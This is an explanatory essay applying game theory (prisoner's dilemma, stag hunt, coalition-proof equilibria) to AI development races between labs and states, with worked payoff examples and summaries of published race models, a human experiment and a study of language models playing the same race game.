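# Unilateral and joint commitment as ways out of harmful AI development races

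## Why a race can be bad for everyone and still continue

An AI race is a competition in which several developers, which may be companies (often called "labs") or states, each try to build the most capable artificial intelligence systems before their rivals do. A developer in a hurry spends less time on testing and safeguards, and a serious accident with a very capable system could hurt all of the developers and many people who never took part in the race. Every developer may wish the whole field would slow down, yet keep going at full speed anyway.

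There are two kinds of proposals for getting out of this position. In unilateral commitment, one party restrains itself first, whatever the others do. In joint commitment, several parties commit to restraint together. Which can work depends on what each party stands to gain or lose and what it believes about the others. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on other people's choices, provides terms for describing these incentives and beliefs.

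Each party has two basic choices, racing (developing at full speed) and restraint (slowing or stopping for safety). A party's best response is the choice that gives it the best outcome, given what the others are doing. A dominant strategy is a choice that is the best response whatever the others do. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which no party gains by changing its own choice while the others keep theirs. An outcome is Pareto-inferior when another feasible outcome is better for at least one party and worse for none.

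Under these definitions, a Nash equilibrium can be Pareto-inferior. The equilibrium test considers only changes that one party makes alone, while the Pareto test also covers outcomes that require several parties to change course together. A race can therefore continue even though it is bad for everyone, because no party would do better by changing course on its own.

### Burglars, railways and large groups

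Economists and political scientists worked out much of this logic during the Cold War. *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1960) describes a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Both would be happy for the burglar to leave quietly. But each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, and the other may be about to only because he thinks the same. Schelling had in mind the United States and the Soviet Union, whose weapons worked best in a surprise attack.

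Most of the later discussion uses two games, which Jervis (1978) compares in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*. In the stag hunt, which comes from Rousseau, hunters who all stay at their posts catch a stag and eat well, but if one runs off after a rabbit, he gets the rabbit and the rest get nothing. Every hunter's first choice is the stag, but a hunter will go for the rabbit if he doubts that the others will stay. In the prisoner's dilemma, each party's first choice is to defect while the other cooperates, so it has a reason to defect even when it trusts the other completely.

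Jervis found an example of this reasoning in a 1903 British army memorandum about railways near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. If Britain built a line and Russia did not, Britain would gain a good deal. If Russia built alone, Britain would be much worse off. If both built, they would spend a lot of money and neither would gain an advantage. On this reasoning, it was better for Britain to build. Jervis points out that the memorandum never mentioned the possibility that neither side would build.

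In *The Logic of Collective Action*, Olson (1965) argued that rational people in a large group will not act on a common interest, even when they all agree on the goal and how to reach it, unless somebody coerces them or rewards each member separately for contributing. Social scientists had commonly assumed that they would. Small groups are harder to predict, because their members may act voluntarily for the common purpose, though they usually do less than would be best for the group, and the largest member tends to contribute more than its share. The few leading AI developers in a race are a small group in this sense, which is one reason to work through the cases instead of assuming that they will not cooperate.

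### Two labs and a prize of 100

Suppose two labs divide a prize worth 100, which could be profit, influence or whatever else they want. If both hold back, each gets 50 and there is no disaster. If one races while the other holds back, the racer gets 80 and the other 20, but with probability *p* a disaster leaves both with nothing. If both race, they again split the prize evenly, and the probability of disaster is *q*.

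The expected payoff is the share multiplied by the chance that no disaster happens. A lab that races alone can expect 80 × (1 − *p*), the lab that holds back 20 × (1 − *p*), and two racing labs 50 × (1 − *q*) each. If *p* is 0.2 and *q* is 0.4, the lab racing alone can expect 80 × 0.8 = 64, the lab that holds back 20 × 0.8 = 16, and each lab 50 × 0.6 = 30 if both race. The cases below differ only in these two probabilities.

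| Case | *p* | *q* | Both restrain | Race alone | Restrain alone | Both race | Kind of game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.4 | 50 | 64 | 16 | 30 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| B | 0.4 | 0.6 | 50 | 48 | 12 | 20 | Stag hunt |
| C | 0.6 | 0.9 | 50 | 32 | 8 | 5 | Restraint is dominant |

The numbers are illustrative, not estimates of the danger from any real system. The simplified set-up assumes that restraint carries no risk, that the labs are equally strong, and that a lab loses only its prize in a disaster. Formal models of AI races derive such payoffs from assumptions about speed and safety instead of choosing them directly.

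In case A, if a lab's rival holds back, the lab gets 64 by racing and 50 by holding back. If the rival races, the lab gets 30 by racing and 16 by holding back. Each lab does better by racing whatever its rival does, so mutual racing is the only Nash equilibrium. It gives each lab 30, which is Pareto-inferior to the 50 each would get if both held back.

Case B has two equilibria, mutual restraint and mutual racing. A lab now does slightly better by holding back if its rival does too (a payoff of 50 rather than 48), but it still does better by racing if its rival races (20 rather than 12). Which equilibrium the labs reach depends on what each expects the other to do.

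In case B, suppose a lab believes its rival will hold back with probability *x*. Restraint is then worth 50*x* + 12(1 − *x*) to the lab and racing is worth 48*x* + 20(1 − *x*), so restraint is better only when *x* is above 0.8. A lab that is 75 per cent confident that its rival will hold back should therefore race, even though both labs like mutual restraint best.

In case C the danger is so great that a lab does better to hold back even if its rival races, with a payoff of 8 rather than 5. Two labs that both see the payoffs correctly would not race. If labs raced despite these payoffs, the cause would probably be a mistaken belief about *p* or *q*, and better evidence would help more than a treaty.

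Two comparisons settle which case applies. Racing pays against a restrained rival when 80 × (1 − *p*) is more than 50, that is, when *p* is below 0.375. Racing pays against a racing rival when 50 × (1 − *q*) is more than 20 × (1 − *p*). (There is a fourth combination. With *p* at 0.2 and *q* at 0.7, each lab wants to race only if the other does not, which game theorists call chicken.)

Jervis separates offensive from defensive reasons to defect, and we can measure both in the example. In case A, a lab's offensive gain from exploiting a restrained rival is 14 (64 − 50), and its defensive gain from matching a racing one is also 14 (30 − 16). In case B, there is no offensive gain, and the defensive gain is 8. Jervis thought that the fear of being exploited does most to drive such conflicts, and the figures support this for stag hunts. Suppose an arrangement raised the payoff of the lab left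 behind in case B from 12 to 20, perhaps by guaranteeing it a share of the winner's proceeds. Restraint would then be at least as good as racing whatever the rival did, so a lab would no longer need to be 80 per cent confident of its rival's restraint. In case A, the same kind of guarantee would raise 16 to 30 but leave the offensive gain of 14 unchanged, so both labs would still have a reason to race.

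A stag hunt can easily become a prisoner's dilemma. Schelling modeled a stag hunt in which peace is worth 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack 0.5, being its victim −0.5, and a simultaneous attack 0. He then gave each side some probability, known to both, of attacking through irrationality or error. He was looking for a spiral in which each side's fear feeds the other's, but found none when the players were rational and well informed. At a probability of 0.2 on each side, peace was worth less than before but was still the best choice for both. At 0.8, the game had become a prisoner's dilemma, and only a binding agreement could have kept the peace. With these payoffs, the change occurred at a probability of 0.5.

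Restraint breaks down more easily in Case B. If each lab has more than a 20% chance of racing after it has settled on restraint, because a manager panics or a new chief executive changes course, the other lab does better to race from the start. The stag hunt then becomes a prisoner's dilemma, even if the labs' wishes have not changed.

### What one lab can change by itself

A race is in equilibrium when no party can gain by changing its own choice while everyone else's choices stay the same. In case A, a lab that stops while its rival continues sees its payoff fall from 30 to 16, and in case B from 20 to 12, so neither lab wants to stop on those terms. People sometimes take this as proof that restraint by one party is futile, but it doesn't establish whether the rival would in fact continue or whether the payoffs have to stay as they are.

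A single party's act can therefore end the trap if it changes what the others do, either directly or by changing their payoffs or beliefs. The main tool for this is commitment, whose essence Schelling describes as a "voluntary but irreversible sacrifice of freedom of choice". He gives the example of a man who wants to buy a house that the seller knows is worth $20,000 to him. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third person that he will pay no more than $16,000, and he forfeits $5,000 if he does. Any higher price would now cost him over $21,000 including the forfeit, which is more than the house is worth to him, so the seller can either take $16,000 or lose the sale.

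The bet works only if the seller can see it and nobody can undo it. Schelling notes that the seller might offer the third person a modest sum to release the buyer. A lab's public pledge has the same weakness if the people entitled to enforce it would rather waive it.

The buyer's commitment in the house sale works because the seller's best remaining option is to give way. When a lab commits itself to restraint, its rival's best response may be to hold back or to keep racing. In case B, the rival gets 50 by holding back and 48 by racing, so one lab's visible and irreversible stop would end the race, and that lab would get 50 instead of 20. In case A, the rival gets 64 by racing and only 50 by holding back, so it would keep racing and take the prize.

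Even in case B, the margin is only 2 points. If *p* were 0.35 instead of 0.4, a lab that raced against one committed to holding back would get 52 points, and the committed lab would get 13. A lab that stops first because of such a calculation therefore needs to be fairly sure of it. Promising to hold back only if the rival does too limits this risk, but requires some way to tell what the rival is doing.

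Restraint can also make sense for a party that cares about more than the payoffs in the table. Suppose a lab in case A counts a disaster as a loss of *D* on top of the lost prize, because it cares about the people who would be hurt. If its rival races, racing is worth 30 − 0.4*D* to the lab and restraint is worth 16 − 0.2*D*. If its rival holds back, racing is worth 64 − 0.2*D* and restraint is worth 50. Either way, restraint is better for the lab once *D* is above 70. Stopping alone is then a reasonable choice, because it cuts the probability of disaster from 0.4 to 0.2. But a rival that does not share the lab's values still prefers 64 to 50 and keeps racing, so the remaining 0.2 probability of disaster persists.

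A change in both labs' payoffs would end case A. Suppose each lab had to forfeit some sum if it raced. Racing beats restraint by exactly 14 whether the rival races or holds back, so a forfeit of more than 14 would make restraint the better choice either way. Olson's separate reward would have the same effect if each lab received more than 14 for holding back. But if only one lab accepts the forfeit, its rival's payoffs are unchanged and the rival still does better by racing. The lab that accepted then ends up with 16, so neither wants to sign before the other.

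### Moving together

Nash's test considers only changes that one party makes alone, but labs that can talk to each other might change their strategies together. The mathematician Robert Aumann proposed a test for this in 1959. *Acceptable Points in Games of Perfect Information* (Aumann, 1960) calls a set of strategies a "strong equilibrium point" if no coalition can change its strategies and make all its members better off while everyone outside it plays as before. A coalition can be a single party, a few parties or all of them. Aumann intended the idea for games that the same players repeat endlessly, to describe a steady state that no group would want to leave.

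If the labs play just once, mutual racing fails Aumann's test in both cases A and B, because both labs would gain by switching to restraint together. Such a change of choice by several parties at once is called a joint deviation. In case B, mutual restraint passes the test, because a lab that abandons it alone drops from 50 to 48, and no joint deviation gives both labs more than 50. In case A, every outcome other than mutual racing also fails, because at least one lab would gain by switching to racing on its own, so no outcome passes.

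A test that no outcome can pass is little help in predicting what the labs will do. In *Coalition-Proof Nash Equilibria I*, Bernheim, Peleg and Whinston (1987) study situations in which players can discuss their plans freely but cannot make binding commitments. Any agreement must then be self-enforcing, meaning that each party keeps it out of self-interest. A self-enforcing agreement has to be a Nash equilibrium, they observe, but that is not sufficient, because a group may still find a joint move that suits all its members better. Such a move counts against the agreement only if it is itself self-enforcing, and an agreement is coalition-proof if no group has a move of this kind.

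Moreno and Wooders (1996), in *Coalition-Proof Equilibrium*, use a prisoner's dilemma to show the difference between strong and coalition-proof equilibrium. Two players get 0 each if both defect and 1 each if both cooperate. Mutual defection is not a strong equilibrium, because both players would gain by switching to cooperation together. But either could then get 2 by defecting alone, so an agreement to cooperate is not credible, and mutual defection is still coalition-proof.

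Case A works the same way. If two labs racing at 30 each agreed to stop, the agreement would be worth 20 points to each, but either could then get 64 instead of 50 by racing while the other held back. Mutual restraint in case A therefore needs something to sustain it, such as an enforceable contract, a regulator, a forfeit of more than 14, or future dealings valuable enough to be worth protecting. In case B, the labs need help only in reaching mutual restraint. Mutual racing is not coalition-proof there because, once both labs have switched to restraint and know it, neither has a reason to start racing again.

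Talk alone may still not be enough in case B. A lab that secretly meant to race would also want its rival to hold back, since it would then get 48 instead of 20. It would therefore give the same assurances as an honest lab, and the rival has to be more than 80 per cent confident in them before holding back is its better choice. Evidence that a lab has stopped is more useful here than a promise that it will.

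### Labs and states

Whether a commitment is joint or unilateral depends on who counts as a party. If one country passes a law that fines any lab for racing, the law binds all the labs under its jurisdiction at once, and none of them has to go first. Pollution laws work the same way. One person's decision to pollute less makes no noticeable difference to the air, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* notes, so we pass laws that force everybody to pollute less.

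Internationally, the same law amounts to one country stopping first. If two states replace the two labs in case A, the state that passes the law gets 16 while its rival gets 64. No legislature has the power to fine both states. Jervis starts from this problem, arguing that because no authority can make and enforce international law, a cooperative policy that benefits a state when others cooperate may bring disaster when they do not. He adds that, unlike the hunters in the forest, states have leaders who cannot bind their successors, so even a state that is content today may want something different after a change of government.

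Governments and companies may also have different payoffs. A government is responsible for the citizens a disaster would harm, so it may assign a disaster a much larger *D* than a company does, and it might find restraint worthwhile even when the labs in its country do not. But it may also fear military inferiority more than any company fears losing market share, which would make restraint less attractive.

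A national law can still help with the race between states, because it is harder to reverse than a minister's promise. Schelling observed that American negotiators hold a firmer position when Congress has fixed their terms by statute and will not meet again in time to change them. For the same reason, a statute that restrains a country's labs could make that country's restraint more believable abroad, at least until the legislature next sits. If the race is a stag hunt, that added confidence might be enough to persuade the other state to stop, but in a prisoner's dilemma the other state would only learn that it could pull ahead.

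## Working out which kind of race it is

The first step is to work out the payoffs, because a remedy that works in a stag hunt can fail in a prisoner's dilemma. The payoffs depend on the size of the prize, the level of danger, who would suffer from a disaster, who is ahead, and what each party believes.

The prize matters because of the gap between what the winner and the loser get, which was 80 to 20 in the two-lab example. The gap shrinks if followers can copy the leader cheaply, or if most of the value comes from using AI rather than inventing it. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) for the American research organization RAND, notes that the United States may be concentrating on building the most advanced models while China concentrates on spreading their use. If so, the two countries are partly pursuing different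 prizes.

The danger that matters here is the part that speed adds, but surveys usually measure beliefs about the total. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) cites data from more than 2,700 researchers, of whom 38 to 51 per cent saw at least a 10 per cent chance of a disaster on the scale of humans permanently losing control. A researcher could give that answer and still think that slowing down would barely change the odds.

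It also matters whether a disaster ruins only the careless party or everyone. In the first case, a lab can protect itself through restraint. In the second, restraint protects it less because it remains exposed to its rival's carelessness. The size of the lead matters too, because a party far in front can slow down and still win, while a party far behind may see cutting corners on safety as its only chance.

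Differing beliefs can override all of this, because the lab that sees less danger can lead both to race. Suppose one lab believes the probabilities of case A in the two-lab example, and its rival believes those of case B. The more optimistic lab races whatever its rival does. If the worried lab knows this, it expects a payoff of 12 from restraint and 20 from racing, so it races too.

### Four models and their assumptions

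*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) presents the earliest of the models below, in which several teams choose how much safety to give up for speed. As Roussel and colleagues summarize the results, teams skimp on safety most when they are nearly level, and knowing too much about each other's progress makes things worse. The model also assumes that a disaster can be no worse for a team than being at the mercy of a victorious enemy. A team that expects to lose to such an enemy therefore has nothing more to fear from cutting corners, which makes racing more likely in the model.

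*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race in which only the unsafe developer bears the risk. Two developers must complete a fixed number of steps to win a large prize. A developer that ignores safety works *s* times as fast, but with probability *r* it suffers a setback and loses everything it has earned.

In a short race the prize outweighs everything else, which makes the conditions simple. If the prize is worth 1 and earnings are measured per unit of time, two careful developers get 1/2 each. Two careless ones finish *s* times as fast but lose their winnings with probability *r*, so they average *s*(1 − *r*)/2 each. Mutual restraint is therefore better for both when *r* is above 1 − 1/*s*. If only one is careless, it takes the whole prize and averages *s*(1 − *r*), while the careful one gets almost nothing.

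Han and colleagues find that when developers imitate whoever is earning more, safe behavior spreads only if *r* is above 1 − 1/(3*s*). If carelessness makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, the two boundaries are 0.33 and 0.78. The range between them is a "dilemma zone", where the developers would all be better off careful but drift into carelessness. Below 0.33 they are better off careless, and Han and colleagues warn that regulation there could do harm. However, they measure welfare by the developers' own average payoff.

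The dilemma zone contains two of the games from the two-lab example. A developer with a careful rival does better by being careless when *s*(1 − *r*) is more than 1/2, which here means *r* below 0.67. The race is a prisoner's dilemma when *r* is between 0.33 and 0.67, and a stag hunt when *r* is above 0.67. Between 0.67 and 0.78, mutual restraint is an equilibrium, but imitation does not lead to it, because a developer who thinks its rival is equally likely to be careful or careless still does better by being careless.

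The race's length can reverse the result. With *r* at 0.6, careless developers take over in short races and careful ones in long races, where earnings along the way matter more than the final prize. Han and colleagues report that their conclusions hold when a setback hits every participant. One reason may be that the loser of a short race has little left to lose.

In the RAND model, a disaster always harms both parties equally. Two countries are developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most economic and military tasks. Each chooses a baseline pace or an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk. The country that develops AGI first receives *A* and the other receives *B*. If only one accelerates, the other still comes first with probability *x*, which is less than one half. If either accelerates, both lose *c*.

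A country that accelerates against a restrained rival raises its chance of coming first from 0.5 to 1 − *x*. It gains (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) and loses *c*. If the gain is larger than *c*, the race is a prisoner's dilemma. If *c* is larger, it is a stag hunt, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game. With *A* at 100, *B* at 20 and *x* at 0.3, the gain is 16, so the race is a prisoner's dilemma if *c* is 10 and a stag hunt if *c* is 20.

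Restraint never becomes the dominant strategy in this model, however large *c* is. Once its rival has accelerated, a country bears the full cost whatever it does, so holding back only lowers its chance of coming first. Abraham and colleagues list this assumption among those that future work could change. If one accelerating country instead creates a cost of *c*₁ and two create a cost of *c*₂, restraint is the better reply to a racing rival whenever *c*₂ − *c*₁ is larger than the gain from racing, which is 16 in the example. Whether it makes sense to stop alone thus depends on how much danger a second racer adds. In the two-lab example the second racer does add danger, which is why case C could occur there.

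Abraham and colleagues also model countries that invest and earn over repeated rounds until AGI arrives by chance. In the simplest version, each country keeps to one pace throughout. Restraint can then be an equilibrium even if the single-round game is a prisoner's dilemma, provided careful development earns more in the meantime. With a cost of 10 and a 10 per cent chance of AGI in each round, a careful country would have to earn about 0.67 more per round than it would as the only country racing. But if faster releases attract customers, racing earns more in the meantime, which makes restraint harder.

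Roussel and colleagues use a similar set-up to ask when a moratorium on superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human ability in almost every economically relevant domain, would serve a state's own interest. Their paper is a preprint, and two of its seven authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which called for a prohibition on superintelligence in October 2025. In the model, a safe win is worth 1 to a state, and a safe loss is worth 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. A racing state that wins has a 15 per cent chance of losing control of its system, which would do harm *C* to both states. A pausing state that wins faces no such risk. Unlike Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, they allow *C* to be greater than 1, so a disaster can be worse than defeat.

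Because only the winner's conduct matters for safety, a state that pauses and still wins has prevented a possible disaster. That gives it a reason to pause even against a racing rival, which is missing from the RAND model. For two equally capable states, the formulas in the paper's appendix give these thresholds:

| Winner's advantage (*W*) | Technological uncertainty (σ) | Racing is dominant if *C* is below | Pausing is dominant if *C* is above |
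|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |

The states are in a prisoner's dilemma below the lower threshold and in a stag hunt between the two thresholds. In the first row, a state would join its rival in pausing once it thought losing control was 1.6 times as bad as a safe win was good. Greater uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence lowers both thresholds, because a sprint is then less likely to decide the race.

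A lead can change the game even if the stakes stay the same. If *C* is 2 and the other values are those of the first row, two equal states are in a stag hunt. But if one state is far enough ahead to win 88 per cent of the time when both follow the same policy, it does best to pause whatever the other does, and the follower does best to race. Roussel and colleagues call this "Subversion". If *C* were above about 3.6, the follower would prefer to pause too.

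These results support careful development more directly than they support a ban. A state that "pauses" in the model can still win the race, so it has only slowed down. The 15 per cent figure also comes from surveys about the overall danger of AI, yet in the model a state can avoid all of that danger by pausing.

### Is the AI race a prisoner's dilemma?

The AI race is a prisoner's dilemma if a country would keep going even when it was sure that its rival had stopped. People who think it is one usually point instead to what would happen to a country that stopped alone. In October 2025 James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, whom Roussel and colleagues quote, wrote that a unilateral moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". He mentioned that the head of the Chinese company Alibaba had announced a plan to reach superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment.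 But a country that stopped alone would lose out in a stag hunt too, so this argument doesn't show which kind of race it is.

There is a good argument that a country would accelerate even if its rival held back. If AGI brings lasting military and economic dominance, *A* − *B* is enormous, and a country that accelerates alone has an excellent chance of gaining that dominance. A government would give up that chance only if it thought the added danger was very large. Abraham and colleagues observe that American policy stresses national leadership in AI, and the White House called its July 2025 plan *Winning the Race*.

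Katzke and Futerman, in *The Manhattan Trap*, and Young, in *Who's Driving?*, instead see the race as a trust dilemma, or stag hunt. In Roussel and colleagues' summary of their case, a race makes both war between great powers and loss of control more likely, so rational states should prefer mutual restraint. The argument is strongest if the danger grows with the prize. A system powerful enough to give one country lasting dominance would probably also do the most damage if it escaped control, and would give rivals the strongest reason to attack before it was finished.

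In the RAND inequality, if the cost *c* is always some fraction *k* of the gap between winning and losing, the size of the prize cancels out, and racing is dominant only if *k* is less than 0.5 − *x*. With *x* at 0.3, a cost equal to a fifth of the gap is enough to end the prisoner's dilemma. Abraham and colleagues treat the cost and the prize as independent, but acknowledge that a link between them could change what the countries do.

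The two sides therefore disagree mainly about quantities that nobody has measured, and a government will act on its own guess. Roussel and colleagues think governments increasingly see the danger as large. They cite the 28 countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks in 2023, the government AI safety institutes that followed, and a 2023 poll in which 43 per cent of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI might cause human extinction. This is evidence of concern, but a government can set up a safety institute and still put winning first. Roussel and colleagues themselves see limited room for a moratorium at present.

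Planning for a prisoner's dilemma seems safer until there is better evidence. In the two-lab example, a forfeit large enough to end the race in case A would also end it in case B, while reassurance can work only in case B. But forfeits are harder to negotiate, and parties that insist on them might miss a chance to settle a stag hunt by simpler means.

### Why a stag hunt can stay stuck

Even if the parties are in a stag hunt and know it, they may go on racing. In case B, a lab needs to be 80 per cent confident that its rival will hold back before it does so itself. It loses 8 if it holds back while its rival races, but only 2 if it races while its rival holds back, and 8 ÷ (8 + 2) is 80 per cent.

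If both labs fall short of that figure, both will race, and seeing the other race will make each less confident still. A lab also has to consider what its rival believes. It may be sure that the rival wants mutual restraint, but if it suspects that the rival is only 75 per cent confident in *it*, it should expect the rival to race.

Better evidence of danger can help even if the race remains a stag hunt, because it can lower how confident a lab must be that the other will hold back. If the probability of disaster when one lab races rises from 0.4 to 0.5, the required confidence falls from 80 to 50 per cent. If instead the probability when both race rises from 0.6 to 0.7, the required confidence falls to 60 per cent. In the RAND model, the required confidence is the gain from racing divided by the cost, *c*. With a gain of 16 and a cost of 20, it is again 80 per cent, and doubling the cost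 halves it to 40.

### People playing the race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in such a race. They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 completed the experiment. Each participant played a company competing with one anonymous rival. In each round, both companies chose simultaneously between Safe development, which moved a company forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps and gave a larger immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds, and from the fifth on, each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last.

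The company in front at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied companies split the prize. But a winner that had played Unsafe could suffer a setback and lose everything it had earned in the race, a risk the loser did not face. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had played Unsafe, multiplied by 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the participant's group.

Fernández Domingos and Han first analyze a simplified game in which each player must be always Safe or always Unsafe. If the maximum risk is *r*, two Safe players can expect 59 units each and two Unsafe players 68 × (1 − *r*) each. When a Safe player meets an Unsafe one, the Safe player can expect 5.4 and the Unsafe player 121.6 × (1 − *r*). Below a maximum risk of about 0.132, both players are better off if both are Unsafe. Between about 0.132 and 0.515 the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and between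 about 0.515 and 0.921 it is a stag hunt. Above about 0.921, Safe is the better choice whatever the rival does.

The groups facing maximum risks of 60 and 90 per cent were both in the stag hunt range. By the same calculation as in case B, a player choosing between the two strategies would need to be about 68 per cent confident in the rival at 60 per cent, but only about 3 per cent confident at 90. Yet after the first round, participants in both groups played Unsafe about 56 per cent of the time, compared with 64 per cent in the 10 per cent group.

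Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would play Safe more often at 90 per cent than at 60, and that people's willingness to gamble would help predict their choices. The data supported neither prediction. They added the 10 per cent group later, after the first results did not match their model.

Part of the explanation may be that participants could mix the two actions. Someone who plays Unsafe once and then copies the rival beats an always-Safe player by half a step, with very little risk of a setback. When the analysis includes players who copy, always playing Safe is not an equilibrium at any of the three risk levels. At the 90 per cent risk level, the only equilibrium strategy is to start Safe and then copy. So a race can look like a stag hunt when the parties must choose between always playing Safe and always playing Unsafe, but stop being one when they can play Unsafe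 occasionally.

The best predictor of an Unsafe choice was the rival's previous move, with the odds of playing Unsafe roughly twice as high after the rival had done so. The finding in the paper's title, that falling behind drives people to play Unsafe, has weaker support. It comes from an exploratory analysis, and the estimate applies to rounds after both players had chosen Safe. It was just statistically significant when the analysis accounted for each player's first move (*p* = 0.048) and not significant otherwise (*p* = 0.113). In contrast, the estimates for players who had just played Unsafe suggest that those further ahead were more likely to do it again. Fernández Domingos and Han caution that none of these associations establishes a cause.

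### Language models playing the race

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2026) compares how human participants and seven large language models played the first five rounds of the same two-player game. People played Unsafe 56 per cent of the time. The rate was 17 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, 22 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, 33 per cent for Claude Opus 5, and between 73 and 83 per cent for three of Google's Gemini models. GPT-5.4-nano came closest to the human average, at 54 per cent.

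Players with similar averages still played differently. Pham and colleagues sorted the sequences of moves into eleven common patterns, and people used all eleven. GPT-5-nano's play fell almost entirely into three mostly safe patterns, while about half of GPT-5.4-nano's sequences fitted none of the eleven. The effect of falling behind also varied. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano played Unsafe more often in last place than in the lead (33 against 20 per cent), but the order reversed when its instructions described a more risk-seeking executive. Position made little difference to GPT-5.4-nano's play.

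Among the models that Pham and colleagues tested this way, instructions describing the most risk-seeking executive instead of the most cautious one raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points. In the human data, a person's measured willingness to gamble was almost unrelated to how often they played Unsafe. A company that asked a language model to simulate its rivals could therefore get almost any answer, depending on how it described them.

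It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues ran their main comprehension test on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time, but correctly updated the state of the race only 22 per cent of the time and calculated expected payoffs only 17 per cent. That result may not hold for the other seven models, but it shows that a model can choose plausible moves without being able to follow the race.

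### From the game to companies

The human experiment can show how people respond when the experimenters fix the payoffs. It provides some evidence that players in a stag hunt do not automatically settle on mutual restraint, even when restraint requires very little trust, and that people tend to respond to unsafe play by playing unsafely too. Both are reasons to doubt that companies would slow down just because mutual restraint was in their interest.

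The experiment cannot show which game AI companies are in, because that depends on the real prize and the real danger, and the experimenters set their own values for both. The participants were also individuals playing for a couple of pounds against a stranger they could not talk to. AI companies have boards, investors, regulators and reputations. They can negotiate with each other, and they often do not know how far their rivals have got.

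The biggest difference between the experiment and a real AI race is who gets hurt. In the experiment, a setback could hit only a winner or a player who tied for first place, so players could avoid the danger by falling behind. This is why starting Safe and then copying the rival became the only equilibrium when the maximum risk was 90 per cent. Against an Unsafe rival, the copying player stayed half a step behind and never faced the risk. In a real AI race, falling behind would not protect a company if the leader's system caused a disaster for everyone.

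## Estimating what one party's restraint achieves if rivals keep racing

Once the parties know which kind of race they are in, each can estimate what it would gain and lose by holding back alone. In case A, a lab that stops alone gives up 14 points and lowers the probability of disaster by 0.2, so stopping makes sense only if it counts the harm to other people as more than 70 points (14 / 0.2). In case B, it gives up only 8 points for the same reduction, so the threshold is 40.

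The reduction in risk is usually harder to estimate than what a lab gives up by stopping. In the example, stopping reduces the risk because each racing lab adds some danger. But if the danger depends only on the most advanced system in the world, as in the RAND model, and the two labs are equally advanced, a disaster is as likely with one lab racing as with two. In case A, *p* would rise to 0.4, and the lab that stopped would get 12 instead of 30 without making anyone safer, so no amount of concern for other people would justify stopping. A lab that was clearly ahead could still do some good by stopping, because the most advanced system would stop improving until somebody caught up.

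### Rivals may slow down or speed up

The reduction also depends on how the rivals respond. Economists call two parties' choices strategic complements if more restraint by one makes the other want more restraint, and strategic substitutes if it makes the other want less. In case B, a lab gains 8 points by racing if its rival races but loses 2 if its rival is restrained, so restraint is a complement. In the game of chicken, with *p* at 0.2 and *q* at 0.7, a lab loses 1 point by racing if its rival races but gains 14 if its rival is restrained, so restraint is a substitute. In case A, restraint is neither, because a lab gains 14 points by racing whatever its rival does.

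A classic warning from environmental economics is that when countries' efforts are substitutes, one country's restraint can lead others to do less. Hoel (1991), in *Global environmental problems*, studied a country that cuts its emissions by more than its narrow self-interest requires, perhaps to set a good example. Brandt (2003), in *Unilateral actions*, explains that the example can fail because all countries benefit from the total cut, and each further ton cut is worth less than the one before. When one country cuts more, the others therefore gain less from their own cuts and make fewer of them. If they offset half of an extra six-million-ton cut, total emissions fall by three million tons.

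Brandt reports that Hoel found one country's cut could even raise total emissions. That cannot happen in the simple version above, because the other countries offset only part of the cut. It requires an additional factor, such as later negotiations in which the country that has already made its cut has a weaker bargaining position.

*Free trade and global warming* (Copeland and Taylor, 2005) shows, however, that in a world with trade, emissions cuts by rich countries can lead poor countries to cut emissions out of self-interest. The paper splits a country's response to foreign cuts into free riding, leakage (dirty production moving to places with looser rules) and an income effect. The first two effects have parallels in an AI race, where rivals can free-ride on the safety that one lab's restraint provides, and customers and researchers can move to labs that are still racing.

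### One lab out of three

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, uses a model to quantify these responses. In the model, three labs go through a "takeoff period", which begins with AI that automates machine learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses how much of its compute (its chips, data centers and electricity) to spend on making its models more capable. At full speed, each lab spends half its compute this way, the period lasts 18 months, and the probability of catastrophe is 75 per cent.

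Going slower gives safety research more time to accumulate, which makes every later model less dangerous, but the lab also spends more months operating dangerous models. Gan adds up the hazard, the rate at which a disaster occurs at a given moment if it has not occurred yet, over the whole period. At full speed the sum is 1.39, so the probability of a disaster during the period is 1 − e^(−1.39), or 75 per cent.

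The main quantity in the model is a lab's hurdle, the amount of hazard one more month of delay must remove for the lab to accept it. For a racing lab it is 8.3 per cent a month, or 0.083 off the sum. We can rebuild this figure from the lab's incentives. Arriving a month earlier raises a lab's expected payoff by 2.75 per cent, of which 0.25 comes from discounting, because the lab gets its money sooner, and 2.5 from better odds of winning the commercial prize. But each lab's systems supply only a third of the industry's hazard, so one lab's delay removes only a third as much as the same delay by all three. The lab therefore requires three times 2.75 per cent, which is 8.25 per cent.

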